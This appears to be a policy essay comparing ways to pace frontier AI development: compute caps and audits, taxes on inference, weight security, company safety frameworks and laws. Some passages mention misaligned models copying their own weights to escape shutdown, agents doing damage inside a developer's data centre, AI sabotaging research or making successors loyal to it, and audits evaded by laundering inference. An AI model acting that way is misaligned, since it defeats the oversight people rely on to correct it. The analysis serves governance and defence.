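| Loss of control | Slows research gradually, but leaves existing data centres and better algorithms alone | Stops large training runs and research towards more capable general AI |
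| Misuse | Delays stronger models | Prevents stronger models for as long as it holds |
| Job loss | Makes AI scarcer and more expensive as demand grows | Lets firms go on adopting current models |
| Useful activity lost | New capacity for customers, medicine, cyber defence and safety research | New general-purpose models and some machine-learning research, possibly for decades |

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has major drawbacks. It would give up the American lead in AI, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that continuing the race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The agreement exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but it would delay general-purpose models that can do medical research.

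The draft, which dates from November 2025, says governments must control inference as well as training once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it or could substantially automate AI research. Leading developers now believe they are close to automating AI research, so a government that adopted the agreement today might need much more intrusive controls on inference. Those controls could also slow job loss and ordinary misuse, but the agreement would then lose much of its appeal as a halt that leaves existing uses alone.

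### Protecting model weights

Better security for model weights helps against both misuse and loss of control without delaying customers' access to models, because customers never need the weights. A thief could use the weights to run the model without its safeguards. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to outside computers would be much harder to switch off.

Some of the protection comes from the size of the file. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer's system limits each account, whether an employee's or an AI agent's, to sending out five gigabytes a day. One account would need 200 days to copy the whole file, which would give the security team many chances to notice. The limit wouldn't affect a customer who receives a few pages of text.

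As part of a plan to extend the American lead, IFP recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. This security also matters for a slowdown, because a developer that slows down gains little if a rival can steal its best model. The AI Futures Project argues that a purely American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or distil.

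Weight security does nothing about models whose weights are already public, and it does not stop a customer from tricking the official version into helping with an attack. It also does not stop a rival from training its own model on the outputs, or a misaligned agent from doing damage from inside the developer's own data centre, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But it places unusually little burden on anyone other than the developer's staff, and it would be worth having even if governments never slowed AI.

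### Moving computing power from research to customers

Some limits reduce one risk and may increase another. Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing power out of capabilities research, and most of it would go to customers. Their illustration gives these shares, which don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
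| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies would log everything their chips do, sort the work into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on research needs audits like these, even a rule about which models may do the research. Otherwise, a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

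Larsen and Dean think additional checks could keep the auditors' error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive them. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building ever more capable AI) by a year. The estimate assumes the cap starts in January 2027, less than two months after they published the plan. The 15% cap is also tighter than the 19% limit in the illustration. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

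A year is almost three times the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait before internal use, but Larsen and Dean think it is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project goes further by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Companies would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could use. Raising the minimum for customers to 100% would amount to a pause, although staff could still look for cheaper ways to run existing models.

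A cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to research slows research most at the beginning. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter as much computing power for research. But if the company's total doubles every year, it takes only about 2.1 years for research to have as much computing power as before the cut. Serving more customers could shorten this time, since it brings in revenue to buy more chips. If the total grew 2.5-fold each year, it would take about 1.6 years.

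The AI Futures Project admits that capping AI R&D at a constant share of compute causes most of the delay at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is least useful. It also suggests that a regulator could lower the share as capability rises. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) value the cap mainly for its immediate effect and expect more lasting benefits from keeping the newest models out of AI research.

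### What more customer use could mean for jobs and misuse

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the plan gives customers about 2.7 times as much computing power. If total computing power were doubling every year, they would have reached that amount after about 17 months without the plan. The plan lets them use it sooner, but with models that improve more slowly.

These changes have opposite effects on jobs. Take the earlier example, in which today's models could replace 6% of workers if every firm used them fully. Now suppose that the plan halves yearly progress, from one percentage point to half a point, and that cheaper and more plentiful AI raises the share of firms using it by 25 points a year instead of 15. The share of the workforce displaced would be:

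| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4% | 3.9% | 10% | 15% |
| Computing power moves to customers | 3.0% | 4.9% | 8% | 10.5% |

On these invented numbers, the plan makes job loss worse for almost four years and less severe after that. A worker close to retirement might reasonably oppose it, while a student might support it.

The early harm could be smaller, because computing power is only one obstacle to adoption. If customers' total spending stayed the same, the price of inference would have to fall by about 63% for them to use 2.7 times as much. That would hardly matter to the insurer in the earlier example, which could already replace a $20 clerk with a $1 model. It would matter more where AI is now only slightly cheaper than a person, or where a firm can't get as much capacity as it wants. A government that adopted the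 plan could also tax inference, but the tax would discourage some of the use that the plan relies on for revenue.

The effect on misuse depends on whether criminals can already afford enough inference. Someone who writes fraudulent emails can already afford all they need. A gang that wants thousands of agents to search for software flaws would benefit more from lower prices. Suppose that a developer receives a billion requests a day, one in a million comes from a criminal, and safeguards stop 99% of those, so that ten get through each day. With 2.7 times as many requests and the same share from criminals, 27 would get through.

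Larsen and Dean's illustration raises the computing power for safeguards roughly in proportion to customer use, enough to check each request as thoroughly as before. But the safeguards would have to stop about 99.6% of harmful requests to keep the number that get through at ten. At the same time, slower research would delay models that can help with worse attacks. For catastrophic misuse, this delay probably reduces the risk more than the extra requests increase it.

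### Whether faster diffusion is a cost or a benefit

IFP regards wider use as one of the main benefits of pacing. Its version starts with an agreed threshold for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into serving customers, building new applications like AlphaFold, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, as long as an advance like Claude Mythos didn't arrive every day.

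Defenders would benefit from some of the extra capacity. Software companies could run more searches for flaws, and officials could use AI to help prepare for an epidemic. IFP also warns that without a careful plan, public alarm could push politicians to adopt a cruder measure such as the data-centre ban.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds a strategic reason. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and using more of it for deployment would put more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Parrack argues that the country could therefore slow its research without losing its advantage. But those AI workers could also speed up the job losses and the handover of military decisions that other supporters of a slowdown want to prevent.

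IFP is optimistic partly because it defines a serious risk as an acute threat to national security or public safety. That definition excludes unemployment that builds up over several years and the gradual loss of skills in courts and benefits offices. Someone who cares about those risks could accept IFP's case for stronger defences and still prefer that chips sit idle rather than make it cheaper to replace staff with AI.

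A regulator could also move computing power from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models this policy with limits on how much service customers lose and how late each new capability may arrive. In the model, if going at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the policy reduces the risk to 51%, with most of the shift made early. If the original risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point in either case.

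This seems to count against Larsen and Dean, in whose illustration about 32 of the 45 points taken from research go to customers and only about seven go to safety research. But the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every capability, so the model can't show what a long slowdown would achieve. It better supports the narrower claim that moving a few more of those points from customers to safety research could reduce the risk considerably.

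### When inference feeds training

Moving computing power to customers slows research only if the developer can't turn the customers' use into better models. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that inference can be part of training. A developer can let a model work on hard problems for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model to produce them quickly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model on harder problems. The chips are doing inference for much of this process, which still produces a more capable model.

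Larsen and Dean allow for this by counting customer inference as capabilities work if the developer trains on it. Before the change, such inference makes up two of the 19 percentage points that serve customers. If the developer kept training on the same proportion after the change, it would make up more than five of the 51 points, and capabilities work would total about 24%, not the 20% in their illustration.

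The AI Futures Project would ban developers from training on customer data and from buying data that other companies' AI generated. Without the second rule, a developer could sell inference to a friendly company, which would use it to produce and grade training examples and sell them back. The chips would appear in the audit as serving a customer.

Auditors could look for suspicious patterns, such as one customer buying a very large amount of inference and sending data to the developer. But some customers have contracts that prevent the developer from keeping transcripts, so auditors could not read what the model had done for those customers. The auditors would have to rely on the developer's records of what went into each new model, and on employees willing to report false records.

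## Fitting a combination of limits to a threat

Developers and governments already tie particular limits to particular risks, mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few of these rules deal with job loss, and none sets a pace for the whole industry.

### Limits already in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the simplest structure. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. According to eWeek, OpenAI considers its original framework, which dates mostly from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

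Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around published risk reports, outside review and a roadmap of safety goals, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and a review before internal use.

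The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds harmful manipulation to its list of dangers. It requires a safety review before release and, for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, also before large-scale internal use.

GovAI, a British research centre, notes that company frameworks like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ operations, and a voluntary code of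 practice explains how developers can comply.

| Rules | Main dangers | Before release | Internal use and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misalignment | Risk reports and safeguards against misuse | Review before internal use |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement | Safeguards at the "High" level | Safeguards during development at the "Critical" level |
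| Google DeepMind's framework | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Safety review | Safety review for models that could greatly accelerate AI research |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Developer must judge the risks acceptable; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | The code applies the same test to development and use |
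| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Weapons; cyberattacks; models that evade control | Published report on the model and its risks | Framework must cover internal use |
| US voluntary testing framework of 2026 | National security risks | Government testing, if the developer agrees | No duty |

These rules roughly follow the common pairing. Misuse mostly triggers limits on release, and automated AI research triggers limits on internal use. Cyberattacks belong in both categories because a model that can hack other people's computers may also be able to escape from its developer's.

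A weakness of California's law is that it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them write those frameworks and change them, provided they explain why. If a company removed a promise to pause from its framework, the law would no longer require it to keep that promise.

The company's thresholds and the law's may also classify the same model differently, so OpenAI keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal thresholds for computing power, while its older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

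EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic says that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

By the end of November, Anthropic was using different limits for different problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It had also restricted employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). And it had postponed training its next model so that it could first improve alignment and the security of its weights. Each limit acts at the stage where the problem arises,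 but Anthropic decides when to lift it.

### Choosing between a cap and a tax

The next choice is the type of limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a regulator should fix the amount of an activity or its price when it doesn't know exactly how much the activity is worth to firms. If the activity turns out to be unusually valuable, firms can do more of it under a tax by paying more, while a cap holds them to the fixed amount.

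For small changes, Weitzman's result is:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what firms gain from one more unit, c is how quickly that gain falls as firms do more, and b is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises. A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose a regulator sets what it believes is the right limit on research compute. It then turns out that each unit is worth 10 more to developers than the regulator expected. If c is 2, the results are:

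| | Harm rises gently (b = 0.5) | Harm rises steeply (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal change in computing power | +4 units | +1 unit |
| Change under a tax | +5 units | +5 units |
| Change under a cap | None | None |
| Loss from using a tax | 1.25 | 80 |
| Loss from using a cap | 20 | 5 |

Developers who pay a tax buy five more units in both cases, because they respond to their own gains and the tax rate, which don't depend on how steeply the harm rises. Five is close to the right number when harm rises gently. When it rises steeply, only one of the five is worth having, and the other four do so much damage that it is better to keep the cap and forgo all five.

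felipecalerof uses the same reasoning to recommend caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for harms such as unemployment. A regulator could also combine the two by issuing a fixed number of permits that companies can trade, as governments do with carbon emissions. felipecalerof thinks this suits AI less well. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, whereas a unit of computing power does more harm in frontier AI research than in a typical start-up.

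### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The argument for caps is simplest when the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and will happen if research compute passes some threshold between 145 and 155 units. More research adds no risk up to 145 units. Each unit beyond that adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, or an expected loss of 100, so a cap at 145 is the obvious choice.

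Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each unit in that range adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, which raises the expected harm by 10. The harm is still sudden, but the expected harm rises by the same amount with each unit. This makes b zero in Weitzman's formula, so the regulator should prefer a tax of 10 per unit.

Nobody knows how much research would lead to a loss of control, which is a serious problem for the rule that sudden harms call for caps. But there are other reasons to prefer a cap for that risk.

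AI research may not have diminishing returns, although Weitzman's formula assumes that each additional unit is worth less to the developer than the last. If AI speeds up its own development, the value of each additional unit may barely fall, and small mistakes in the tax would then cause large changes in the amount of research. With c at 0.1 instead of 2, the developers in the example would buy 100 more units than the regulator planned, instead of five more. felipecalerof adds that the companies willing to pay the most may also be the most dangerous, especially if the danger comes from AI improving itself.

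The other reason is that regulators need time to notice that a developer has crossed the threshold. If testing takes a month and capability grows by four points a month, a developer may be four points into the dangerous range before anyone knows. If capability grows by only one point a month, the overshoot is at most one point. felipecalerof therefore wants to limit how fast capability grows, so that tests can catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. A tax can't guarantee any particular speed, and developers may become more willing to pay it as their research gets more productive.

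The uncertainty therefore favors an adjustable cap on the rate of research over a permanent ceiling set at a best guess. But felipecalerof notes that a cap on each company's research binds only the leaders, so the rest catch up, and that a company might split in two to get a second allowance.

### Comparing four complete packages

felipecalerof's package combines limits on research compute with a tax on capable deployed models, but neither lets a regulator hold back a particular model that has turned out to be dangerous. A company could stay within its research allowance, pay its taxes and still release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

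Amodei's five principles fill that gap. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block both releases and internal work.
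- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a new model could help improve its successors, would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limiting research compute but prefers to block training and deployment until safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He also wants a defined process for deciding what to block, so that the decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Anthropic's experience in June, when a sudden government order led it to shut down two models, shows why such a process matters.

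Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. The five principles largely omit those effects too, although Amodei named serious economic disruption as a major risk in September.

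The AI Futures Project lists four options and suggests starting with the easiest to enforce, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would then replace the pause with either minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. The fourth and most ambitious option is to limit each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors.

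The group's illustration shows how difficult a risk limit would be to set. It supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it works this out as an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If each company ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be:

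1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

The group's figure of 18 months is for how long the most dangerous stage would last at full speed, but regulation is supposed to make it last longer. If it took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit to about 0.6%. The regulator would also have to limit the total, or a company could comply with the monthly limit for years while the risk added up.

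Leicht, who writes about AI policy, groups the possible measures into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, and speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. He thinks a lasting policy would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but he warns that they seem fairly easy to game.

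He mainly worries that politicians will act in a panic if nobody has prepared a better plan. They might shut down a company or two, ban new releases or order companies to use all their computing power for customers. The last of these is one way to carry out the AI Futures Project's opening pause. The group sees that pause as a stopgap while the government prepares a replacement, so he and the group disagree less than it seems. But the pause could last a long time if Congress couldn't agree on what should replace it.

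| Package | Strongest against | Leaves largely uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| felipecalerof | Rapid capability growth; job loss | Release of a particular dangerous model; misuse of existing models |
| Amodei | Misuse of new models; loss of control | Job loss; open-weight models already published |
| AI Futures Project | Loss of control | Job loss, which more customer use could increase; everyday misuse |
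| Leicht | Progress too fast for institutions to handle | Harm from models already in use |

The packages differ most on whether regulators can judge safety. felipecalerof doubts that regulators could agree on what counts as safe enough, since experts disagree about what the danger is. He thinks a general slowdown might be easier to agree on. Amodei prefers to make progress depend on safeguards. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system of risk assessments ideal, because it would reward a company for making a model safer as well as for slowing down. But it warns that companies would press assessors for favourable results, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power, by contrast, applies to every company equally.

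That is a good reason to begin with measurable limits and give safety assessments more weight as assessors build a track record. None of these packages would work equally well for every threat, so the details depend on the threat.

### Three threats and possible responses

The following table gives a possible response to each of three threats. The dates and thresholds are starting points that a government would adjust as it learned more.

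| Threat | Limits | Start when | Relax when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is very good at hacking, and open-weight rivals are six months behind | Only vetted defenders may use it, and the developer may not use it for AI research | Tests show that it finds serious flaws no public model can find | Defenders stop finding serious new flaws, or after four months |
| Existing models displace workers rapidly | An adjustable tax on inference, with wage insurance | In exposed occupations, more people lose jobs than find new ones for two quarters | New jobs outnumber losses for two quarters |
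| AI greatly speeds up AI research, and alignment is uncertain | Developers may use only models at least nine months old for capabilities research, and large training runs must pass a safety gate | Evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of progress, or expect it to within six months | Investigators can reliably find hidden flaws in the newest models |

### A model that is very good at hacking

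In this case, how long secrecy is worth keeping depends on how soon open-weight rivals catch up. In the earlier patching example, dealing with a flaw took 89 days, so defenders with a six-month lead could deal with anything they found in about the first three months before rivals caught up. After those three months, vetted organisations gain less from further secrecy, while everyone else is still waiting for the model.

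A general release after four months, with strong safeguards, would give those other organisations two months to use the model before attackers had an unrestricted equivalent. A company that runs its own software could fix many flaws in that time, but two months would be too short to fix most of those in programs that other people have to update. The government should therefore pay for more maintainers and reviewers from the first day.

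The four-month date should move if the evidence changes. If a rival publishes a similar model in month three, the developer should release its own to ordinary defenders as soon as possible. If the safeguards aren't ready by month four, the developer could wait a little longer, but after month six it would mostly be withholding the model from people who want to defend themselves.

Capping research at only the leading company would be a poor substitute, because it would shorten the defenders' head start. As a supplement, the developer could require human approval before the model's agents act on outside systems, but nobody could enforce that for an open-weight model.

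The effect on jobs would be small, because employers could keep installing existing models. The side effect on loss of control is more worrying, because a developer that can't sell its best model has more reason to use it internally, and could spend the four months building a better one. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would end before the four-month delay does, so the ban on using the model for AI research should last at least as long as the delay. The developer would also have to guard the weights.

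### Rapid displacement by existing models

In this case, employers already have the models, so the main instrument is a tax on inference, which can change gradually as the harm does.

The trigger should depend on unemployment in particular occupations, because the national rate can hide serious damage. Suppose an occupation employs two million people. In one quarter, 60,000 lose their jobs and 25,000 of them find other work. The other 35,000 are only about 0.02% of the American workforce, but if the same thing happened every quarter for two years, 14% of the occupation would be looking for work.

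Congress would probably be too slow to set the rate each time. felipecalerof suggests automatic mechanisms that take effect when the evidence passes a set threshold. The tax might start at 10%, rise by 10 percentage points in each further quarter of excess job losses, and fall by the same amount once new jobs outnumbered those losses. After a year of excess losses, the tax would reach 50%, the rate at which the insurer in the earlier example would switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

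Even then, AI would be far cheaper than the insurer's clerk. Wage insurance therefore has to be the main protection for workers in the worst-affected occupations, and it should start when the trigger is met instead of waiting for the tax to raise enough money.

Displacement may also be less smooth than felipecalerof assumes. If companies save their layoffs for a recession, as Goldman Sachs expects, each additional layoff does more harm than the last because more people are competing for fewer vacancies. In Weitzman's terms, b rises when the government is least able to raise taxes. Requiring several months' notice of large AI-related layoffs would be a modest limit on quantity. It could spread the layoffs out without setting how many jobs AI may replace.

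The tax would do little to reduce misuse and might slightly increase it, since each firm that moved to an open-weight model would help fund tools that nobody can monitor or recall.

The tax could also free a few chips for research. If it cut customer use by a tenth and the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration moved all the spare chips to capabilities research, the company's research compute would rise by about 3%. Over time, lower revenue could reduce research compute instead. A government that was also worried about loss of control could prevent the short-term increase by capping research at its existing level.

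### AI that speeds up AI research

The first difficulty is knowing when this has begun. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

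Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* puts the threshold higher, at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. It estimates that this would probably require automating more than 75% of AI research tasks. Doubling is a better trigger for starting a slowdown, because a government needs time to put auditors in place. If AI's effect on the pace of research grew by half every six months, the government would have six months between doubling and tripling.

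A trigger based on forecasts gives earlier warning than one based on results, but it is easier to dispute. Companies hold most of the evidence and have a commercial interest in the conclusion, so outside evaluators should decide whether the trigger has been met. felipecalerof suggests combining several signs, including researchers' productivity, the share of computing power used for internal research and the growth of capability scores.

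The rule about older models suits this uncertainty well. The AI Futures Project points out that the rule slows progress most if AI is in fact accelerating research, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object. METR's measurements of the length of task that models can handle give a rough idea of the difference. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can manage tasks only 18% as long as the newest model can. If it doubles once a year, the figure is 59%. The rule also postpones the point at which AI can sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

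Larger training runs could still produce a dangerous model without help from newer AI. A safety gate on those runs would deal with that.

A release condition should test whether people can find misalignment when they don't know where it is. One group could plant hidden goals in copies of the newest model while another group tried to find them. If the second group found all 60 of 60 planted goals, it could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in 20 goals of the same kind. But goals that arise by accident may look quite different from planted ones. Success would therefore justify speeding up gradually, with the tests repeated on each new model, but not lifting every limit at once.

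An American slowdown also needs a date for reconsidering it. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have no newer American models and algorithms to copy. A decision nine months into a complete halt would therefore leave roughly three months, and slowing progress instead of halting it should leave more. If researchers still couldn't detect misalignment by the decision date, the government would have to choose between seeking an agreement with China and accepting a risk it had already judged too high.

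This response would delay models that can help with new kinds of attack, giving defenders more time. But if a model stayed near the dangerous level for longer, thieves would have more opportunities to steal it. Existing models would keep displacing workers, perhaps faster if companies moved computing power from research to serving customers. The government should have the inference tax ready before it limits research.

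The rule about older models also conflicts with the response to a model that is very good at hacking. The rule would usually give the public each new model before the company could use it for research. This reduces secrecy, but it also lets criminals use the model before the company's own researchers can. If one model raised both concerns, vetted defenders could get it immediately, the public after four months, and the company's capabilities researchers after nine.
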